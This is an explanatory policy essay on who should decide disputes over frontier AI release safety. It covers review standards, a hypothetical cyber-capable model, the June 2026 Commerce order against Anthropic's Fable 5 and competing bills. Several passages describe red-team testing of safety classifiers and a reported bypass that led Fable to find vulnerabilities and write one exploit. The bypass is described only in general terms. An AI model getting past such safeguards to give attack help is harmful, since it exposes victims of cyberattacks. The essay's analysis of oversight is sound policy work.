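# Who should decide disputes over whether a frontier AI model is too dangerous to release

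## What a contested safety finding is and how agency decisions are reviewed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of such models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers and governments both test these models for dangerous abilities, and they can disagree about the results. An agency may issue a safety finding, an official conclusion that a model does or does not pose an unacceptable risk, and follow it with a stop order, which suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. If the developer objects that the agency misread the tests, or that it is demanding a level of safety that other products don't have to meet,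 someone has to settle the dispute.

The dispute could go to the agency head, such as the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the president and directs the staff who made the finding. It could also go to an insulated adjudicator, someone inside the executive branch whom the officials bringing the case cannot instruct, reassign or freely dismiss. Or it could go to a federal judge, who holds office for life under Article III of the Constitution. Choosing one rarely rules out the others, because a developer who loses before an agency can usually go on to court. When Congress writes a statute, it mostly decides the order in which they rule and how far each must defer to the one before.

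As of early December 2026 no federal statute on frontier AI is in force, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how US courts might treat limits on AI, found no agency with authority to restrict frontier models in general, although the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Otherwise the federal government relies on companies' promises. Six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Their deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). State lawmakers have gone further than Congress, mainly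 by asking developers to write and publish safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The general law governing federal agencies would apply to a new federal regulator except where Congress chose otherwise.

### Four questions inside one finding

An invented case helps. A developer wants to release a model, Harrier. Government testers turn it loose on 20 simulated company networks, and in 14 of them it gets from a single phishing email to control of the whole network without human help. The developer does not plan to ship the model bare: a filter refuses requests that look like attacks. The testers try to get past the filter 200 times and manage it three times. The agency concludes that criminals will use Harrier for ransomware and that the risk is unacceptable. (The choice of cyberattacks is not far-fetched. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the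 recent shift in the AI policy debate to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model and the model's cyber abilities.)

That conclusion bundles four claims, and the developer can concede some while fighting others.

What the model can do is mainly a question of fact. Another team with the same 20 networks could run the test again. The two sides can still argue over what the result means, since the simulated companies may have had no security staff watching. Testers can also miss abilities if they don't find the right way to draw them out, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

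*Do the safeguards hold?* This too is mainly factual, though the facts concern people who will try hard to break the safeguards. Three successes in 200 attempts is a low rate, but at that rate a thousand people trying once each would produce fifteen successes, and any of those fifteen people could publish the method. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to leave a safety margin for this sort of uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers often omit this margin.

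*How likely is serious harm?* The agency has to forecast this, and methods for doing so with frontier AI are still new. Ziosi and colleagues describe one proposed by researchers, in which analysts pick a scenario, break it into steps, set a baseline for what attackers manage without AI, estimate how much the model changes each step, and combine the estimates. In the Harrier case, the agency might suppose that 40 criminal groups each launch 50 attacks a year, that the model raises their success rate from 4% to 6%, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 40 extra successful attacks and $80 million in extra damage a year. The developer thinks that only ten groups would get past the filter and that their success rate would rise by half a percentage point, which gives $5 million. Both sides accept every test result, but their estimates differ sixteenfold because they make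 different guesses about how many groups would use the model and how much it would help them.

Past cyberattacks give forecasters some basis for estimating the risk of future ones. Ziosi and colleagues point out that forecasts of an AI system escaping human control have no such record to draw on, and that a single risk score can give a false impression of precision. Forecasters may have to rely on expert judgment, and nobody has established how well this works for frontier AI.

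*How much risk is acceptable?* No test can answer this, because it is a value judgement. Harrier might also help thousands of companies find and fix their security holes, and someone has to decide whether that outweighs $80 million in ransomware losses. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires developers to reduce catastrophic risk far enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The agency's $80 million, spread over 40 attacks, would not meet that threshold. The agency would have to argue that a single attack could be that large, which is a different forecast with much thinner evidence.

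Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds and apply them differently from one another. It is also unsettled whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a model that is otherwise acceptable.

Risk management standards separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it, but a written finding can easily blur the two. An official who regards any added ransomware as intolerable may give the $80 million estimate too much weight, and readers of the finding would have trouble telling the value judgement from the forecast.

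### From investigation to court

The basic law is the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA, 1946), which divides most agency work into rulemaking, which produces general rules for the future, and adjudication, the "agency process for the formulation of an order". An order is the agency's final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking, including licensing. A refusal to license Harrier and a stop order against it would therefore both be adjudications, even without a trial-like hearing.

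A case begins with an investigation, in which staff request documents, run tests and meet the company. Most cases end there, and the Harrier dispute might too if the developer agreed to a stricter filter. Lawyers usually treat informal and formal adjudication as alternative procedures. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), based on the research that led to the 1946 Act, argues that Congress meant them as stages, with a trial-like hearing only for the few disputes that inspections and conferences could not settle.

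If talks fail, the agency issues an order or a proposed order. The developer may typically hire a lawyer, appear before the agency and learn the grounds for a refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* lists these protections for informal as well as formal cases.

Whether a hearing comes next depends on the statute. *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes three types of adjudication. Type A, used where a statute requires it, has a trial-type hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official with some statutory protection from dismissal. In Type B the law requires some other kind of evidentiary hearing, and in Type C it requires none. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington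 and Sheffner, 2021) found that the vast majority of federal adjudications depart from the formal model. The wording of an AI bill could therefore determine whether Harrier's developer gets to cross-examine the government's testers.

In many agencies, the head can review the tribunal's decision after a hearing and reverse it, on the facts as well as the law. Lawyers call this head review, and it gives the final decision within the agency to the head of the organisation that brought the case.

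After that the developer can sue. Courts presume that Congress wants them to review agency action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA)* (2020). The action must normally be final, and the developer must have no other adequate remedy in court. Suits start in a federal district court unless Congress has sent them elsewhere, often to a court of appeals. Courts cannot review an action if Congress has forbidden review or has given the agency such broad discretion that judges have no standard for evaluating its use. The Supreme Court reads that second exception narrowly, but a statute that let a Secretary block any model for any reason would lead to a dispute over whether the exception applies.

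Judges generally work from the record the agency compiled, so they will usually not consider a test result the developer never showed the agency.

### Who must prove what, and how hard a court looks

When the evidence leaves the decider in doubt, the side with the burden of proof loses. In formal APA hearings, the default is that whoever proposes an order must prove the case for it. The agency therefore has the burden for a stop order, while a developer applying for a license has to show that its model is safe enough. Suppose the adjudicator finds the $80 million and $5 million forecasts equally believable, and the case depends on which is right. Harrier could then be sold under a stop-order scheme but not under a licensing scheme, even though the evidence is the same.

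Free-speech law could change how courts review these decisions. Mark and Scher argue that if courts treat a model or its output as speech, a licensing scheme becomes a prior restraint on speech. The government would then have to justify each refusal promptly and under clear standards, and applicants would need access to a court. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether AI output is speech.

Judges see the case after someone else has weighed the evidence, and the standard of review determines how closely they examine that work. Congress listed the grounds for setting aside an agency's action in section 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2011). Three standards of review matter here.

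Arbitrary-and-capricious review is the usual standard for an agency's factual findings and discretionary choices. Judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained itself satisfactorily, and may not substitute their own judgement. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considers the standard appropriate for factual disputes that draw on an agency's expertise. The standard is deferential, but an agency can lose if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that ran against the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Mark and Scher conclude that an AI regulator would need evidence for its test criteria, consistency in applying them, and a reasonable basis for finding that a model failed. If the agency had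 cleared a rival model that took control of 15 of the same 20 networks, Harrier's developer would have a strong case without having to prove anything about Harrier's safety.

Substantial-evidence review applies to findings from formal, on-the-record hearings. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires more than a scintilla of evidence but less than a preponderance (enough to make something more likely than not). A court can therefore uphold a finding that its judges think is probably wrong. The result of 14 networks out of 20 would easily meet this standard. Whether the $80 million forecast would meet it depends on where the agency got its figure of 40 criminal groups.

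In de novo review, judges decide a question afresh, without deferring to the agency. They seldom review facts this way. The APA allows it if an agency's fact-finding procedures in an adjudication were inadequate, or if new issues come up when the government goes to court to enforce an action that was not an adjudication. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Courts would therefore decide what "catastrophic risk" means in an AI law, but unless Congress provided otherwise, the agency would still largely decide whether Harrier poses such a risk.

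When a developer wins in court, the judges set the order aside but commonly send the matter back to the agency, which may reach the same result with better reasons. Much also depends on whether the court grants a stay, which would suspend the decision during the challenge. Judges consider how likely the challenger is to succeed, whether waiting would do harm that no later ruling could repair, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. In a case like Harrier's, both sides can claim irreparable harm. The developer may permanently lose its lead over competitors if it has to wait, while the agency can argue that once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can take them back.

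### Accuracy and legitimacy

A ruling on what a model can do, or on whether its safeguards hold, is accurate if it matches how the model and the safeguards behave. Deciders can err by blocking a safe model or by clearing a dangerous one, and these mistakes harm different people. Forecasts are harder to check. If officials put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 5% and no attack comes, their estimate may still have been exactly right. A forecast is accurate if it fitted the evidence available at the time, and only a long run of forecasts would show whether a decider tends to get them right. No fact determines how much risk is acceptable, so the closest substitute for accuracy is following whatever standard Congress wrote.

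A decision is legitimate when the people it binds, including those who lose, have good reason to accept it even if they think it is wrong. Legal authority, a fair hearing and published reasons all contribute to legitimacy. So does accountability to voters, though this is in tension with a fair hearing, because an official who answers to an elected president is also open to pressure from that president. A decision can be accurate without being legitimate. Representative Lori Trahan's complaint about the June export controls, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), was "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials could not have answered it by showing that they were right about the danger.

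## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The federal government has forced a released frontier model off the market once, in June 2026. The Commerce Department acted on a report that people could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic thought the problem was minor. The model stayed offline for 18 days, and no judge, tribunal or outside expert ruled on who was right.

### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

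Ten days before it acted against Anthropic, the administration set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a May draft had asked for up to 90 days, but Trump called off the signing.

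The frontier-model section of the order does not authorize officials to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer who disagreed with an NSA designation would therefore have no formal way to contest it, but would have little need to, since the designation doesn't require the developer to do anything. Loring and colleagues thought the scheme amounted to observation rather than oversight because officials could not say no. Commerce soon found the power to do so in a different law.

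### The dispute over Fable's safeguards

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still reach nothing dangerous.

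Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the classifiers. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic and the government give different accounts of what happened after the government learned of the researchers' report.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the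 trick had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Neither side doubted the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. As in the Harrier example, the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards held, how much extra harm a failure would cause, and how much risk was acceptable.

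Everyone agreed that the safeguards were imperfect. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked them for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, none found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Amazon's researchers had found something narrower than a universal jailbreak, and the disagreement was over how narrow it was.

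To test its argument about extra harm, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker and rival models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. On those results, the bypass gave criminals nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had the most to gain from this finding, but anyone with Amazon's report and ordinary access to those models could repeat the comparison. It is less clear whether the bypass would have got more out of Fable against harder targets. Sacks's account implies that it would, while Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

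Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. This is a complaint about consistency, and a court applying the arbitrary-and-capricious standard would expect an agency to answer it.

### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. In it, Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before letting any foreign person use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the license requirement led it to switch both models off for everyone.

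Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company, in private, that it now needs a license for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China, but never one this broad. The government does not publish them. The text came out on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

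Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers on which the letter rested. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation also lets BIS require a license for exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick restricted every foreign person. Both powers also require an export, and a customer who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer, not the model. BIS told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked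 that power.

Rozenshtein still found the legal basis plausible on its face, partly because the export rules define technology broadly enough that a model's answers might count as technology. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not single out any answers.

Lutnick didn't mention cybersecurity in the letter. In an ordinary APA case, judges would assess the order on the reasons the agency gave when issuing it. Commerce would therefore have had to defend a finding about foreign military intelligence, although the dispute was actually about a jailbreak.

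### Who could review it

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the export-control law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The exemption covers the APA's rules on rulemaking, hearings and licensing (sections 553 to 559) and its provisions for court review (sections 701 to 706). Commerce therefore owed Anthropic no hearing under the APA, and Anthropic could not use the APA to argue that the order was arbitrary.

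Congress made two exceptions, both concerning penalties. Commerce must offer a hearing on the record before it can fine a company for breaking the export rules, and the Secretary may appoint administrative law judges for the department's proceedings. Anthropic obeyed the letter, so it had no right to a formal hearing. If it had defied the letter and left Fable running, it would have had that right before any fine, but the hearing would have been mainly about whether Anthropic had broken the order, not whether Fable was dangerous.

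The Act also refers to a committee that resolves disputes between government agencies over export license applications, sometimes by majority vote. The committee does not resolve disputes between an agency and an applicant.

Courts keep a narrower role. Lawfare, writing about a different statute that restricts judicial review, explained that such a restriction does not protect actions beyond the powers the statute grants. Challengers can usually also raise constitutional claims. A judge hearing either kind of claim would mainly ask whether Commerce had the power to act or whether it owed Anthropic a fair procedure, rather than whether the classifiers worked.

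Anthropic, which was already fighting the Department of War in court over a separate matter, cooperated with Commerce and did not sue, according to HSF Kramer (2026). One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore did not settle whether a prompt from abroad is an export, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

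On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick (Liccardo, Obernolte, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*). They asked what evidence the Commerce Department had, whether it had judged rival models by the same standard, and who in the administration would decide whether access could return. They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that they read the Act as requiring. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had since told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

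### How the two sides settled

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable stayed blocked. Anthropic meanwhile worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned on 1 July.

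Anthropic reports that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's technical staff thought well of safeguards that its Secretary had treated as a reason to act. But this is Anthropic's summary, and an adjudicator would have asked the researchers themselves.

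Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them, computing power for government research, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued work already under way, and Anthropic called the outcome constructive. But it negotiated while its best models were offline, which gives a developer good reason to settle whether or not the finding against it is correct.

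### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 without needing a letter. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and it said publicly that the government had requested the limit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told users that this was bad news and that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

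The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that licensing already exists in practice. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The think tank argues that no single step is a license but that together they work as one, and that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatens any developer who declines a request. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate, but it objects to one president holding the power in secret and without legal limits.

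PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, quotes a trade group's call for a formal process. It also quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who called the approvals "almost vibes-based". Industry representatives said they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls.

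The administration replies that the scheme is voluntary, and the text of the June order supports this. Sacks presented the action against Anthropic as a reluctant last resort after the company refused to fix a dangerous flaw. OpenAI could lawfully have turned the request down, but there is disagreement over how free a company is to refuse when refusing might bring a letter like the one Anthropic received. Because the scheme is voluntary, decisions are also harder to contest. A developer that was refused a license could usually go to court, but OpenAI had only a request, so there was no order for a court to set aside.

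### Federal practice since August

The federal government still tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. In May, Commerce announced that CAISI would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, and that it had renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In early August, the White House met the leading AI companies and settled the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House kept the text private, which annoyed smaller labs. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding it. Developers therefore have no published standard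 for checking in advance whether a model would pass.

Officials at CAISI, the testing center now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News ran as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In June, the center's researchers were the people in government best placed to tell the Secretary that the safeguards were good. That may be harder for staff who report to the White House.

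Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

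The deadline for hiring outside auditors under the White House safety commitment comes earlier, on 31 December. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the commitment needs rules for auditors too, so that careless audit firms cannot undercut careful ones. Good audits could give both sides of the next dispute facts that neither side produced, although the companies will be hiring the auditors.

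## The case for leaving the decision to the agency head

Secretary Howard Lutnick's handling of the Fable 5 dispute seems to weaken the case for trusting one official, but supporters of this approach can blame the problems with the June order on the need to use a law written for exports. A law written for release disputes could leave the same official in charge while requiring the official to give reasons, setting expiry dates and letting a court review the decision.

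### Accountability, intelligence and speed

The argument is that no test can settle how much risk to accept. On this view, that choice is political and belongs to someone voters can punish for it, at least indirectly. An elected president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, and Congress can summon the Secretary to defend a decision, which it does not normally do with judges. Hashim and colleagues report that Secretary Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, as lawmakers pursue the alleged diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.

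Voters have only weak influence over these decisions, though. Few people will choose a president because of one AI model, and a president in a second term will not run again. Voters also cannot punish a decision they never hear about, and the White House is keeping its current testing framework private.

Many people who want government control are comparing the government with AI companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI 2026). Its signatories, who ranged from Common Cause to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress to let the government, and not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, drew the same lesson from social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. These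 are good reasons to prefer an official to the developer, but they do not help in choosing between a Secretary, a tribunal and a judge, since all three belong to the government. The case for the Secretary in particular has to rest on the claim that deciding how much risk to accept is a job for politicians.

Another argument is that an agency head can get intelligence about who would misuse a model, which partly determines how dangerous it is. The agency in the Harrier example guessed that 40 criminal groups would use the model, but an intelligence service might know that the real number is 12, or that a hostile state has already bought access. A Cabinet secretary can ask the intelligence agencies directly, while a judge ordinarily sees only what the parties submit. The size of this advantage depends on how the law is written. The only person the FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult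 is an under secretary in the same department. If a developer asks for a hearing, the Act also requires the Secretary to show the developer all the information behind the order, which could discourage a Secretary from relying on anything secret.

Speed may be the strongest practical argument. A Secretary who halts a model by mistake can allow its release later, but nobody can recall published weights. The developer loses money in the meantime, but most people would rather risk that than a catastrophe. Judges can also act fast, but only when someone brings them a case.

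### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill mentioned earlier, shows how a law could give an agency head this power. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with Representatives Lori Trahan and Scott Franklin among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

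That phrase is broader than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk has to be near but the disaster may not be. A model on sale today that could help cause a disaster in 2030 arguably presents such a risk now. The definition is narrower about how the harm comes about. Besides reaching the bill's threshold for casualties or damage, the model must do one of three things:

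- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic argued in June that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. It is unclear whether that defence would succeed under this definition. A developer could argue that help is publicly available if a competitor's public model gives it. But the bill separately excludes information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), which suggests that the drafters did not want one developer's release to excuse another's.

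A case might begin with a warning from outside government. Under the bill, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess developers' safety measures. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom and supports the bill, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for anyone to write perfect, permanent rules. He wants verifiers the government can rely on.

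The Secretary would then consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official the Secretary appoints, but would not need that official's agreement. In an emergency the Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing that the danger was too imminent to allow it.

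A final order requires more work. The Secretary must state the facts and main reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding, the department must also apply them to the case and attach the results. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none could skip the technical assessment.

Orders can be narrow. For Harrier, the Secretary could bar sales to the public but let vetted security firms use the model, or allow a release once the filter stopped a particular kind of attack. An order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the risk. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers fine-tuned or merged versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on the original's outputs, so Harrier's developer could not avoid the order by making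 small changes and renaming the model.

A developer that objects to a provisional order can ask for a hearing. The Secretary may name a hearing officer but makes the final determination. Section 8 sets no qualifications for the hearing officer and gives the officer no protection from dismissal. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this term or use the familiar phrase "preponderance of the evidence", which suggests that its drafters wanted a standard that is easier to meet.

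After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has exclusive jurisdiction, and can then appeal. The judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in effect during the case unless the judge suspends it.

Together, these lenient tests mean that a developer could lose at every stage without anyone deciding that its risk estimate was wrong. Suppose the department thinks there is a 10% chance that a criminal group will use Harrier to cause a billion-dollar outage, while the developer's equally careful analysis puts the chance at 0.5%. The department has to show only a foreseeable and material risk, not that the outage will happen. At the hearing, it needs adequate evidence to support the order but doesn't have to show that 10% is the best estimate. A judge who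 found 0.5% more convincing would still normally have to uphold the order if the department had reached its own figure sensibly.

Developers would get some protection in return. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an attempt to do it by other means. This might not have stopped the June letter, because the bar on other means applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the ground for acting, and Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as his reason. A Secretary could also call a danger serious but not catastrophic and keep using export controls, which would leave the developer with fewer protections than if the Secretary had called the danger a catastrophic one.

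### The revised FRONTIER Act and the competing bills

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. The clearest change is that the revised bill does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. ARI's president, Brad Carson, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this ban would start at once, while the market for private verifiers would take years to set up.

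A state could therefore impose stricter requirements on a model that the Secretary had left alone, which weakens the idea that one accountable official makes the decision. The rest of the revised bill looks familiar, with a regulator in the Commerce Department, private verifiers, a government power to block dangerous models and no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention no change to who hears a developer's challenge.

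Carson also complained that the July bill let the developer make the first decision about a risky release by weighing the benefits against the dangers. He credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt a release, but thought companies with a strong incentive to release should not make the initial judgement.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would move that first decision to the government. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verification organisations assess it. The change matters most when officials are slow. Under Section 8 an order lapses unless the Secretary renews it, so delay helps the developer, whereas under a licensing regime the model stays off the market until somebody approves it. Hashim and colleagues do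 not discuss who would review a refusal, though by default a developer could sue under the same deferential standard.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the agency head more information. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills and see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model without much of the testing system meant to inform the decision. The sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,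 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the announcement does not specify who would hear a challenge.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to a different Cabinet member, the head of the Department of Homeland Security. That official would consult the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary, and could order that an AI system capable of causing catastrophic harm be slowed or shut down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill comes closest to writing the intelligence argument into law. It would also require developers to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their systems, without which a stop order would be of limited use.

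The Kill Switch Act could clash with the July FRONTIER Act, which bars orders over imminent catastrophic risk under any other law unless that law expressly refers to Section 8. If Congress passed both and the Kill Switch Act lacked that reference, a developer could argue that Homeland Security's shutdown order was unenforceable.

All four bills give the power to stop a model to a department whose head answers to the president. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

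### The Secretary as judge of the Secretary's own order

Under Section 8, one person issues the provisional order, picks the hearing officer, decides the developer's challenge and makes the final finding. The same person later rules on requests to lift the order and decides whether to renew it. That person also appoints the Under Secretary who advises on these decisions.

Even an honest Secretary would find it hard to be impartial. Ruling for the developer would mean admitting that shutting down a major product was a mistake. The Secretary may also want something from the company, such as the early access to future models that Anthropic promised when the June dispute ended.

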